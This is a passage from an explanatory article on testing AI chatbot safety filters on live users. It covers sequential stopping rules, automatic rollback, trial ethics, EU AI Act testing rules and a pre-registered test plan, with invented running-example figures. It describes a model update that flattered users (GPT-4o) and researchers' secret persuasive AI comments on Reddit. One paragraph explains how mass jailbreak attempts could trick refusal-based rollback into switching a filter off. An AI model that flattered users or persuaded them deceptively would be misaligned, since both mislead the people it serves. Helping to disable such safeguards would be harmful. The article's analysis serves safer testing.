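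Looks rarely fall at exactly equal steps, because traffic varies. Gordon Lan and David DeMets dealt with this in 1983 by specifying how much of the error budget a test may have used by each point, in place of the thresholds themselves. If *t* is the share of the planned data collected so far and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a popular choice for a one-sided 5% test is

error used by *t* = 2 × [1 − Φ(1.96 / √*t*)]

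This allows 0.001% after one fifth of the data, 0.2% after two fifths, 1.1% after three fifths, 2.8% after four fifths and the full 5% at the end. Software then finds the threshold that uses exactly the permitted amount. If the second look comes at 43% of the data instead of 40%, the developer enters 0.43 and gets a slightly lower threshold.

The developer still has to know the maximum sample size. In simulations for Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 7% to 8% when it ran past its planned end. A team that misses its criterion at 613,000 conversations therefore can't simply run the test for another week.

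### Tests that allow a look at any time

On some platforms, teams can't plan in advance when to look at the results. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes such planning as typically infeasible for online experiments. Always-valid methods let teams check the results after every conversation and stop the test at any time.

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, built theirs on the mixture sequential probability ratio test. It compares how well two hypotheses explain the data. One is that there is no difference between the arms. The other is a mixture of many possible differences, weighted by a bell curve around zero. If θ is the measured difference, *V* its squared standard error and τ the typical size of the effects in the mixture, the ratio is approximately

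Λ = √(*V* / (*V* + τ²)) × exp[τ²θ² / (2*V*(*V* + τ²))]

The developer stops and declares a difference when Λ reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test. If there is no real difference, the expected value of Λ stays at 1 however long the test runs. Because Λ also can't be negative, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can check the results repeatedly without raising the false positive rate above 5%.

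Suppose a bug in the running example's filter doubles refusals from 1% to 2%, and τ is 0.5 percentage points. After 3,000 harmless requests per arm, with 30 refusals under the baseline and 60 under the candidate, Λ is just over 20. The developer has to choose τ beforehand, but Johari and colleagues found that getting it wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 5%.

The same idea gives confidence sequences, which are intervals that the developer can recalculate at any time. At the 95% level, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the intervals misses the true value. They are wider than ordinary intervals, but *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) kept them under twice as wide across five orders of magnitude in sample size.

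This flexibility can require more data. Johari and colleagues compared their sequential test with ordinary tests on more than 40,000 past experiments. The sequential test sometimes finished sooner but could need two to three times the sample. However, the comparison favoured the ordinary tests because it assumed that experimenters had guessed the effect size correctly. When the guess was off by 30% to 50%, the sequential test typically finished much earlier.

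In Spotify's simulations of one-sided 5% tests with the same maximum sample, group-sequential tests with the correct sample size detected a real effect 89% to 93% of the time, and always-valid tests only 67% to 77%. The simulated effect was 3.16 standard errors, almost the same as in the running example (3.15), so an always-valid test would probably miss a good filter about a quarter of the time. The launch decision should therefore use a group-sequential test. Always-valid tests are better suited to watching for faults, because somebody needs to know about those within hours and the faults that matter most are large.

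Both families assume that new data are independent of old data, and returning users break that assumption. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) showed in a small simulation that standard sequential tests can have false-positive rates well above the intended level when each user's total keeps growing during the experiment. The running example measures each user for 14 days, so its launch looks should count only users who have completed their 14 days. Each look then adds data only from new people.

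### Stopping for harm on weaker evidence

There is a good case for requiring less evidence to stop a test for harm than to stop it for benefit and launch. If the developer stops a test by mistake, it loses some time, whereas a mistaken launch affects every user and leaves no comparison group to reveal the error. People in the candidate arm also didn't choose to bear the risk. According to the University of Washington slides, the boundary for harm can differ from the boundary for benefit.

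The case against stopping early for apparent harm is stronger for safety changes than for drugs. Stopping a drug trial usually returns patients to a treatment that doctors already trust, while turning off a safety filter returns users to a system that gives more unsafe replies. At 200,000 conversations a day, about 840 unsafe replies that a good filter would have prevented would get through during a three-week investigation of a false alarm.

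If the developer stopped the test whenever the rise in refusals was significantly above zero, it would halt the test of a filter with an acceptable rise of 0.04 percentage points at least seven times in ten. If it stops when the rise appears to exceed the 0.1-point limit, it can use a very weak standard of evidence, because a filter near the limit would probably fail the final test anyway.

Suppose the developer stops the test if the measured rise in refusals exceeds the limit by one standard error. This rule would have less than a 1% chance of wrongly stopping the filter that raises refusals by 0.04 points. It would have about a 91% chance of catching, at the first look, a bad filter that raises refusals by 0.2 points, twice the limit. Pocock's threshold would have a 60% chance of catching that filter at the first look, and O'Brien and Fleming's only 6%.

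The test also needs a stopping boundary for unsafe replies, since a retrained model could increase them. The developer can stop if the candidate arm has significantly more unsafe replies at the 5% level, without correcting for repeated looks. This rule would stop a filter with no effect more than 5% of the time, but withdrawing a useless filter does no harm. It would almost never stop a filter that really cuts unsafe replies by 40%.

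### Stopping because the candidate clearly works

*Group sequential analysis of marked point processes*, on trials among plasma donors, gives two ethical reasons for stopping early: to limit exposure to harm and to bring a useful treatment sooner to those who need it. ACTG 076, which tested whether the drug AZT prevented mothers from passing HIV to their babies, is a well-known case of the second. Researchers had planned to enrol 636 mother-baby pairs. With results for 363 births, 13 babies in the AZT group and 40 in the placebo group were infected, giving a z-score of 4.03. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold at the third of five looks is 2.63 for a one-sided 2.5% test. Continuing to the planned end would have meant giving more pregnant women a placebo after the answer was clear.

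The developer of a filter has a weaker version of the same duty to users in the baseline arm and everyone outside the test. But it also has reasons to wait, because stopping early leaves less data on refusals, unfinished tasks and small groups of users, and attackers will have had less time to adapt. A filter shouldn't launch early because one test looks very good while the others are still uncertain.

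Early stopping also exaggerates the measured effect. With O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds, a filter can meet the success criterion at the second look only if the measured reduction is at least 47%. If the true reduction is 40%, every test that succeeds at that look overstates it, so a published figure needs a correction. The overstatement is smaller when the test stops late, because the required reduction is closer to the true one.

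Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of clot removal for stroke patients in which researchers planned to look at the results at 25%, 50% and 75% of 690 patients. The researchers stopped the trial at the first look, when 174 patients had completed 90 days and the odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with the procedure. They had enrolled 221 patients by then, and when they included all of them the figure was 2.28. This is only slightly reassuring, because 47 extra patients couldn't have changed the figure much, and nobody knows what the full 690 would have shown.

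A team can also stop a test because it is unlikely to succeed. Ciolino and colleagues describe a threshold based on conditional power, the chance of eventual success given the results so far, and say researchers typically stop when it is below 10% to 20%. Suppose the filter has reduced unsafe replies by 10% at the third look. Even if the remaining conversations show the hoped-for 40% reduction, the test has only about a 2% chance of meeting the criterion. Stopping for this reason can't create a false success, though it can occasionally end a test that would have succeeded.

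### Automatic rollback during software releases

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a canary test at Netflix, which looks for faults during a release by randomly giving some users the new version of an app and others the old one. Netflix's engineers had been running ordinary statistical tests repeatedly to catch problems sooner, which increases the risk of false alarms. In 100 simulated comparisons of identical versions, tested after every new pair of observations, two ordinary tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while the sequential test raised none.

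In one Netflix release, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos. The sequential test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds, at a 1% false-alarm rate. In another release, videos took slightly longer to start, and the test detected the delay in about 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

The test compares the whole distribution of delays, because an average can hide damage to a minority. The second release increased the median delay by at least 11 milliseconds and the 75th percentile by at least 51. People with slow connections already wait longest and are the most likely to give up. A chatbot filter could do similar damage if it delayed only long replies. Lindon and colleagues also added a rule for ending a test when any difference is smaller than a stated tolerance, since a sequential test might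 otherwise run forever on two identical versions.

Netflix's speed depends on a very large number of events. In the running example, an always-valid test needs about 3,000 requests per arm to detect a doubling of refusals. Unsafe replies are 20 times rarer, so detecting a doubling takes about 60,000 conversations. If 5% of traffic goes to each arm, the test takes about seven hours for refusals and six days for unsafe replies. So automatic rollback suits refusals, errors and delays, but people have to watch for rare harms by other means.

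Rolling back a safety filter also carries a risk that Netflix doesn't face, because correct refusals can trigger the rollback. If a new jailbreak spreads and thousands of people try it, the filter blocks them, its refusal count rises above the baseline's, and the software switches the filter off just when users need it most. An attacker could cause this deliberately. The rollback rule should therefore count only refusals of requests that a grader has judged harmless, or use a fixed stream of known harmless requests. A crash or a long delay can trigger a rollback without a grader.

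### Why stages with different traffic shares can't simply be added up

Increasing the filter's share of traffic halfway through a test can make even a good filter look worse than the baseline. Suppose the filter cuts unsafe replies by 40% in both stages of a rollout, and a jailbreak spreads during the second:

| Stage (invented figures) | Baseline conversations | Baseline unsafe replies | Filter conversations | Filter unsafe replies |
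|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet week, filter on 5% | 950,000 | 190 (20 per 100,000) | 50,000 | 6 (12 per 100,000) |
| Jailbreak week, filter on 50% | 500,000 | 400 (80 per 100,000) | 500,000 | 240 (48 per 100,000) |
| Added together | 1,450,000 | 590 (41 per 100,000) | 550,000 | 246 (45 per 100,000) |

The combined rates misleadingly suggest that the filter increased unsafe replies by 10%, because about 91% of the filter's conversations took place in the dangerous week, compared with 34% of the baseline's. Statisticians call this reversal of the within-week results Simpson's paradox. A larger sample with the same imbalance would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

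If the developer compares the arms within each stage and gives both stages equal weight, the average rates are 50 per 100,000 for the baseline and 30 for the filter, which is the correct 40% reduction. An even simpler option is to leave the canary stage out of the launch decision and keep the shares constant in the main test.

### The stopping rule for the running example

The developer starts with a canary on 5% of traffic and a random comparison group of the same size. Software continuously calculates Λ for the amount by which any rise in refusals of harmless requests exceeds 0.1 percentage points. If the rise is above that limit and Λ reaches 100, the software turns the filter off. This keeps the chance of a false rollback to at most 1%. If these refusals doubled, the software would turn the filter off after about 5,000 requests per arm, or half a day. The same rule applies throughout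 the main test.

In the main test, the developer enrols users in five equal groups, three days apart, and assigns half of each group to each arm. The looks take place when each group has completed its 14 days, at five equal steps up to 613,000 conversations per arm. The thresholds below use O'Brien and Fleming's values for launching and one standard error beyond the limit for stopping. They assume the example's usual baseline rates and a perfect grader. All figures are invented, and changes in refusals and completion are in percentage points:

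| Conversations per arm | Launch if unsafe replies fell by at least | and refusals rose by less than | and completion fell by less than | Stop if refusals rose by more than | or completion fell by more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122,600 | 69% | no launch | no launch | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| 245,200 | 47% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 367,800 | 39% | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 490,400 | 34% | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
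| 613,000 | 32% | 0.07 | 0.37 | test ends | test ends |

The developer launches only if the filter meets all three launch conditions at the same look. Because each condition has its own O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a filter that truly fails any one of them has at most a 5% chance of launching. The developer doesn't allow a launch at the first look, because even a filter with no side effects would rarely have good enough refusal results by then.

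If the filter really cuts unsafe replies by 40%, the test would meet the unsafe-reply condition after an average of about 415,000 conversations per arm, a third fewer than planned. The other two conditions will sometimes delay the launch.

The developer also stops if the candidate arm has significantly more unsafe replies than the baseline arm, such as 81 against 61 at the first look. It also stops if the measured reduction at the third look is below about 16%, because the test then has less than a 10% chance of success. The harm checks can include users who haven't finished their 14 days, since waiting for complete data would delay finding a fault, and stopping by mistake does less harm than launching by mistake.

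Ciolino and colleagues advise boards to treat boundaries as guides, because a board may know things that the formula leaves out. This is sensible for launch decisions. If the filter meets the launch conditions at the third look but the board has heard of a new way to evade it, the board can let the test continue. Stopping for harm, however, should take effect immediately, and the board can restart the test if it finds that a logging error caused the alarm. The launch thresholds don't depend on stopping at the harm boundaries, so restarting the test doesn't raise the chance of a false launch above 5%.

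## When is it acceptable to run the test on users?

A monitoring board can stop a test that hurts people, but the developer needs a good reason to start any test, because users in both arms take a risk they didn't choose. In the invented running example, the baseline arm's 613,000 conversations should contain about 307 unsafe replies. If the filter works as the team expects, it would have prevented about 123 of them. In the candidate arm, the filter will wrongly refuse about 245 extra requests if it raises refusals by 0.04 percentage points. Most of those refusals will only annoy people. But a filter for self-harm content may also refuse someone who has taken too many tablets and is asking what to do, or cut off a person in a mental-health crisis who has nobody else to talk to.

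### Launching without a test is also an experiment

Companies constantly change their products without knowing what the changes will do. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015) argues that people are wrong to be more suspicious of randomising users between two versions than of giving everybody one of them untested. She calls this mistake the A/B illusion. Collins, in *Please experiment on us*, quotes an article in which Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris make the same point about Facebook. When the site started, it gave people a new way to share emotional news, and nobody knew how that would affect their moods.

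Pearson Education, a publisher, drew criticism for showing encouraging messages in its teaching software to students at some schools but not others. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might well have given everyone the worse version, and probably nobody would have complained.

The same can happen with a safety filter. Suppose the filter in the running example raises refusals by 0.2 points, twice the limit. If the developer launches it untested, it will turn away an extra 400 harmless requests a day, and there will be no comparison group to reveal the problem. In the A/B test, the stopping rule would probably end the trial at the first look, after about 700 extra refusals in total.

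Testing delays a good filter, however. The test in the example takes 26 days from the first enrolment to the last look. A filter that works would prevent about 1,040 unsafe replies in that time if everyone had it from the first day, but the candidate arm prevents only about 123. Of the remaining 917 or so, about 123 go to the baseline arm and the rest to people outside the test. Users in the baseline arm are therefore no worse off than users outside the test, and enrolling people faster can reduce the harm more than shrinking the baseline arm can.

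### Do people object to experiments or to bad options?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of the A/B illusion with 5,873 people. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. The average rating was 3.93 for printing the precautions on doctors' badges, 4.35 for putting them on posters, and 2.74 for randomly assigning patients to one or the other.

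The gap was smaller in most other settings, and in one it disappeared:

| Scenario | Object to policy A | Object to policy B | Object to a test of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

In the four experiments where the researchers coded people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy. Nobody had mentioned consent in the single-policy case either. Doctors and other staff at a large American health system reacted like the general public.

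Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that people object to bad options, and that a test contains more options to object to. If 30% of people can't eat a dessert with dairy and a different 30% can't eat one with peanuts, 60% will object to a random choice between the two, even if none of them minds experiments. The fair comparison is therefore between the test and the option each person likes less. When they estimated this for seven of the nine scenarios, the tests scored 3.48 and the worse option 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They thought the other two scenarios were flawed. In the hospital story, for example, only the version with a test shows the director withholding a reminder that might save lives.

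Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, the test scored below even the less preferred policy. About 24% of participants objected to the test without objecting to either policy. Dietvorst and colleagues had criticised two of those four scenarios, but the effect also appeared in the other two, which covered genetic testing and retirement plans. Some people therefore seem to dislike experiments themselves, though 37% of participants ranked the test as the best of the three choices.

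The surveys are less reassuring for a developer than they might seem. Participants compared two policies that both looked acceptable, whereas a safety team believes its baseline is worse than its candidate. Even when people's objections are inconsistent, they can reflect something that matters, such as a wish to know when they are part of a test.

### Power, secrecy and consent

Meyer is right that users consent to neither an untested launch nor an A/B test, but a launch is easier to challenge. When OpenAI gave the flattering version of GPT-4o to everyone, users compared their experiences and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI also acknowledged that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. A person in a small test arm who gets a strange answer cannot tell that other people are getting a different one.

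The developer also earns the revenue and decides who takes the risk, what counts as harm and whether anyone hears about the result. Users can leave in theory, but a pupil whose school has chosen the chatbot or an employee whose firm has built it into the job can't easily do so, and leaving may be harder still for someone who confides in it every night. In the talk slides *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) argues that organisations with captive audiences often have a duty to experiment, because they control who gets what. That is a good reason to find out whether a policy works, but when users can't easily leave, the developer can't defend a test by pointing out that they stayed.

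A company usually launches only what it thinks is good for its users, but an experiment can include an arm that nobody would launch. The dating site OkCupid told some pairs that they were a better match than its algorithm had calculated, to find out whether the suggestion alone would make them get on. Dietvorst and colleagues think that such experiments caused outrage because lying to customers is objectionable in itself. Meyer's argument compares a test with giving everyone one of the same two versions, so it doesn't cover an arm that nobody would launch. Before a test, a developer can check for such an arm by asking whether it would be willing to give either version to every user and tell them so.

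### Equipoise in three cases

Equipoise is uncertainty about which arm of a test is better for the people in it. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group, since an individual doctor nearly always has a hunch about which treatment is better. So a team that expects its filter to work can still test it if informed people outside the team disagree about whether it does more good than harm. The developer can check for this disagreement by asking ten such people, including clinicians and people who handle complaints, to predict the results before the test.

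Even real equipoise doesn't replace consent. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a trial that compared removing a breast with removing only the tumour. Experts may not know which saves more lives, but a patient can still have a strong preference.

Suppose a developer finds that one phrasing makes its chatbot give out lethal drug doses, and it has a patch. If one conversation in 100,000 triggers the flaw, a developer that ran a two-week A/B test on the chatbot's 200,000 daily conversations would knowingly let the chatbot give out those doses in about 14 baseline-arm conversations. There is no equipoise here, so the developer should patch the flaw for everyone at once. It can still learn about side effects afterwards by randomising users between a narrow patch and a broad one. Because it's tempting to call every flaw an emergency, the developer should record why this one couldn't wait.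 Returning to an older version that people have already used, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, needs less justification than releasing a new patch.

The filter in the running example is a better candidate for randomisation. Most experts would expect it to reduce unsafe replies, but they could reasonably disagree about whether the reduction is worth the extra refusals, because nobody knows how many refused users will give up or where they will go. Equipoise can end during the test, which is one reason for the stopping boundaries.

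Changes that affect minors are the most difficult. Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to end long late-night conversations with distressed teenagers and refer them to a helpline. This might protect them, or it might cut some off from the only place they talk about their problems. Clinicians could well disagree, so there may be equipoise. But children generally can't give legal consent, and two weeks is too short to detect much of the harm. The developer may not even know which users are minors.

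Leaving minors out of every test doesn't protect them if they then receive the change untested. Doctors faced this problem for decades with medicines tested only on adults. The developer could look for faults with adult users first, then run a small randomised trial with teenagers who agree to take part and have their parents' consent. Both arms should keep all existing crisis protections. The result may not apply to teenagers whose parents don't know they use the chatbot, so the developer would still have to launch slowly and watch for problems.

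### When the developer doesn't need to randomise unknowing users

A shadow run, in which the filter flags live traffic but blocks nothing, is enough to measure how many harmless requests the filter would refuse, and it puts no user at risk of a wrong refusal. But the filter will sometimes flag a reply that could kill someone, and the user will still receive it. For the most severe categories of harm, the developer should let the filter block what it flags and estimate the number of wrong refusals from the blocked requests.

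Replaying old conversations is a good way to test a retrained model that might behave dangerously, because no user sees the new replies. In 2025 OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were using downloaded posts from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. No forum member received an AI's argument as part of the test.

An opt-in group is best when the change is deliberately noticeable or could affect someone's emotional state. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced plans for an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some models before launch and give feedback. But volunteers aren't typical users. Meyer and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for experiments may think better of research than others do, and an enthusiast who has signed up for an early version may tolerate refusals that would make a nurse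 stop using the model. Randomising within the volunteer group makes the comparison fair for those people, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for anyone else.

Researchers can study even hidden influence without entering a community uninvited. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to versions of a chatbot built for the study. One version quietly argued against the participant's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

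### What happened at Facebook and on Reddit

For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 users, hiding some positive posts from some users' news feeds and some negative posts from others'. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published the results in 2014. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The researchers treated agreement to Facebook's general data policy as consent. Cornell's ethics board decided that it didn't need to review the work, because Facebook had collected the data and the university's researchers had seen only results.

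Many people were furious about Facebook's experiment. The journal published a statement of concern that users might not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out. Later that year, Facebook announced stricter internal review of research on sensitive subjects. Meyer and five other ethicists published a mostly favourable assessment of the experiment's ethics, and 28 more people signed it. The measured effect was tiny, and Facebook's algorithm was already choosing what people saw. But some of the 689,003 users in the experiment may have been depressed, and the researchers had no way to identify or help them.

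The University of Zurich's 2024–2025 experiment involved far fewer people and more deception. Its researchers used language models to write comments on r/changemyview, which then had 3.8 million members and banned undisclosed AI comments. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), they set up 34 accounts, but 21 were soon hidden from other members. The other 13 posted about 1,700 comments. Some were written as if by a rape victim or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. To personalize the replies, the researchers used a second model to infer each target's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts, according to the draft paper quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

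The researchers told the moderators only afterwards. They said they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, and that asking for consent would have made the study unrealistic. The moderators replied that they would have refused. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Cornell researcher Sara Gilbert, who argued that the study had damaged the forum itself, because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. A developer that counts only harm to individuals would miss this damage.

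Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the study's leader a formal warning but judged the risks to users minimal and wouldn't try to block publication. The researchers then decided not to publish. Before the study, the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The university now plans stricter reviews and wants researchers to consult online communities first.

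Neither experiment tested a safeguard or could have made its subjects safer. A filter test has a stronger justification because some participants may benefit directly. But the developer would still rely, as Facebook did, on terms of service that few users have read.

### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, the main research-ethics regulations, known as the Common Rule, cover research on people that federal agencies carry out or fund. Universities often apply similar standards to their other research. The Common Rule usually doesn't cover an A/B test that a company pays for itself, however risky the test is. Drug and medical-device trials have separate rules, and Maryland extends the federal standard to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it.

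The rules also depend on whether a test counts as research, which federal regulators define as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to general knowledge. Meyer and colleagues note that hospitals often classify tests like the one with badges and posters as quality improvement, which needs neither ethics review nor consent. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, a comparison of medical and technology trials, adds that randomising people may not be enough to make an evaluation research. A developer that registers a test and intends to publish it so others can learn from it is closer to the definition than one that only wants to improve its product. If a university is involved, the developer should expect to need a review.

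Ethics reviews can focus on who sees the data and overlook what happens to users. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin describe testing Covid-19 vaccine advertisements on Meta's platform in six countries. The university's review board exempted the study and didn't require consent because the researchers saw only totals. That was reasonable for mild advertisements, but a user who receives a dangerous reply in the baseline arm suffers the same harm whether or not researchers can see their name.

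The European Union's AI Act regulates some live tests directly. It generally exempts the testing of AI systems before they go on the market, but this exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", according to the text of the law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). Article 60 allows developers to test high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit checks and education, on real people before sale. Under Article 61, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the developer must first obtain freely given, informed consent. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Article 61 also requires the developer to tell them how to ask for the system's decisions about them to be reversed or disregarded, and to give them a copy of their consent.

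The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, widened the scope for live testing and postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the testing rules previously covered only systems that counted as high-risk because of their purpose. A new Article 60a lets national governments permit tests of AI in certain other regulated products, such as cars and aircraft, if the developer and the authorities agree on a testing plan. Article 76, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets regulators suspend a test, end it or require changes.

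Article 60 requires appropriate protection for children and disabled people during these tests. But under Article 76, authorities may waive that condition when the test takes place in a regulatory sandbox, a programme where they supervise the test themselves.

These consent rules probably don't apply to the running example, because the chatbot is already on the market and general conversation isn't normally a high-risk use. They would apply if the developer wanted to test a new exam-marking system on real pupils before selling it. Other parts of the Act apply to ordinary chatbots. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Since August 2026, developers have also had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an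 AI. A company that copied the Zurich design in the EU would probably break that rule.

### Reading people's conversations

Measuring harm requires processing private conversations. In the running example, a model grades about 1.36 million of them, and people read roughly 4,760. The people mostly read conversations that look dangerous, where users are also most likely to mention an illness, a crime or a suicidal thought. European data-protection law applies alongside the AI Act and is stricter about health information. Users who agree to let a company improve its products with their data may not expect a stranger to read about their overdose.

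Williams and colleagues offer a partial model. Software removed account identifiers and identifying details from the 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in their replay study before they used them, and they published only overall rates and comparisons. But a conversation that describes a rare disease and a small town may still identify someone after their name is deleted. A test that leaves out people who refuse data use, as the replay study did, may also miss harms that only they suffer.

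De-identification also creates a safety problem. If a reader finds that someone received suicide instructions last week, nobody can contact that person once the link to the account is gone. The developer can keep the link in a separate, encrypted file that only a small response team may open, under written conditions and with a record of each use. That weakens privacy somewhat, but less than letting every reader see account names.

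### Protecting the people in the test

An independent monitor should review the plan before the test and the data during it. The Zurich committee gave sensible advice that the researchers were free to ignore, so the developer should agree in writing that the monitor can block the test. Some monitors should come from outside the company, including a clinician if the filter affects mental-health conversations.

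The developer should exclude people from randomisation when a wrong refusal could do serious harm. Someone who mentions an overdose should get the best available crisis response whichever arm they are in. The test won't measure the filter's effect on those conversations, so the developer will have to study them with written test cases. Exclusions should depend on facts that both arms record in the same way before the filter acts. Otherwise, they will bias the comparison.

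A developer can tell users about a test without revealing how the filter works. It could explain that some users are getting a new safety filter this month, that it doesn't yet know whether the filter works better, and how to report a wrong refusal. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a resource for medical researchers, has notes on one of Meyer's talks that propose telling patients frankly that nobody knows which option is better and asking for their help. Attackers might use such a notice to look for unfiltered accounts. If the developer thinks this would ruin the test, it can inform people afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends consent, or an explanation at the end, for tests that involve sensitive topics or possible deception.

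An opt-out is harder to design for a safety filter than for a page layout, because the people who most want to avoid the filter may be the ones it is meant to stop. The developer could let any user withdraw their conversations from human review and analysis, but keep the filter on their account. If many withdraw, the developer should report how many did so in each arm.

Follow-up is the easiest duty to forget, because the launch decision doesn't depend on it. If the filter wrongly refused someone's question about a drug interaction, the developer can send an apology and an answer. If a user in the baseline arm received dangerous medical advice, the developer should correct it as soon as a reader confirms the mistake, even if the test is still running. The correction will slightly change what those users do next, so the developer should plan to count the original unsafe reply and record the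 correction. After the test, the developer should tell participants the results, even if the filter failed.

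## What belongs in the written plan, and what if it must change?

Promises to users, like thresholds, bind a team only if they are written down. A complete plan would let a stranger with the data decide, without asking the team anything, whether the filter should launch. If the stranger had to ask what counts as a conversation, or how to handle one the grader leaves unlabeled, the team would be answering after it had seen the results.

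### The running example's plan

Most of the entries below come from earlier sections, and all the figures are invented. The sample size of 613,000 conversations per arm needs adjusting because it assumes that conversations are independent and that the grader catches every unsafe reply. If heavy users raise the requirement by a factor of 1.6, the grader misses 10% of unsafe conversations, and five looks at the data add 4%, each arm needs about 1.1 million conversations. About four in five of the chatbot's users would have to take part.

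| Item | What the developer writes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Baseline: the model, system prompt and filters in use on 1 March, with version numbers, frozen until the last look. Candidate: the same plus the new filter at a fixed blocking threshold | Choosing a weaker baseline, or retuning the filter halfway |
| People | Logged-in users who start a conversation during enrolment, except staff, paid testers and accounts already marked as automated. Anyone who mentions an overdose gets the same crisis response in both arms | Removing inconvenient users afterwards |
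| Assignment | Random, by user, half to each arm. A company account counts as one user | Refused users retrying in the other arm |
| Success criterion | Share of conversations with an unsafe reply in the 14 days after a user enters the test. The reduction must exceed 20% | Changing the metric, the period or the target |
| Regression constraints | Refusals of harmless requests rise by less than 0.1 points. Task completion falls by less than 0.5 points | Reducing harm by refusing everything or answering vaguely |
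| Grader | Exact model version, instructions and settings. People check every flag, 3,000 risky unflagged conversations and 1,000 others. The test is void unless the grader demonstrably catches more than 80% of unsafe replies from both systems | Choosing the grader that gives the best result |
| Size | 613,000 independent conversations per arm (about 1.1 million actual ones). One-sided tests at 5%, with 80% overall power if the filter cuts unsafe replies by 40% | Extending a test that narrowly failed |
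| Looks | Five, at equal steps. No launch at the first, then z-scores of at least 2.77, 2.26, 1.96 and 1.75 on all three tests. Stop if refusals or completion overshoot their limit by one standard error, if unsafe replies rise significantly, or if the third look shows a reduction below 16% | Repeated peeking, and leaving users exposed to a bad filter |
| Missing data | People read every conversation that the grader declines to label. Any still unlabelled count as unsafe in the candidate arm and safe in the baseline arm. If the arms differ in size by more than chance allows, nobody sees outcomes until the team finds the cause | Losing the failures along with the records |
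| Groups | For medical questions and each of ten smaller languages, refusals rise by less than 0.5 points. The launch leaves out any group where the data don't show this | Hiding damage to a minority in the average |
| Other tests | Skilled attackers succeed in at most 12 of 1,000 attempts. The candidate answers all 500 written requests about overdoses | Ignoring harms too rare for live traffic |
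| Decision | Launch only if the filter passes all three live tests at the same look, and both other tests | Letting one good result excuse a bad one |
| Override | One named executive, with written reasons from a fixed list | Quiet exceptions |
| Warnings | Twenty testers and a public reporting address, with the outside monitor deciding what to investigate | Ignoring harms that nobody predicted |
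| Publication | Results within 60 days, whatever they are | Burying a failed test |

The executive may decline to launch a filter that passed, and need only record why. Launching a filter that failed should also require the monitor's agreement, on listed grounds such as a new attack that has made the baseline far more dangerous since the test began. A close result shouldn't be on that list, because a team that narrowly misses its target will always think the result was close. Either way, the developer publishes the result as a pass or a fail.

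To catch qualitative warnings, the twenty testers talk to both systems before the main test without knowing which is which. If six or more think something is wrong with the candidate, the monitor looks into their reasons before the launch goes ahead. OpenAI had no such rule when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update. During the test, the monitor reads users' complaints separately for each arm, because a complaint that comes only from the candidate arm is much more informative than one that comes from both.

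### Gaps that are easy to leave

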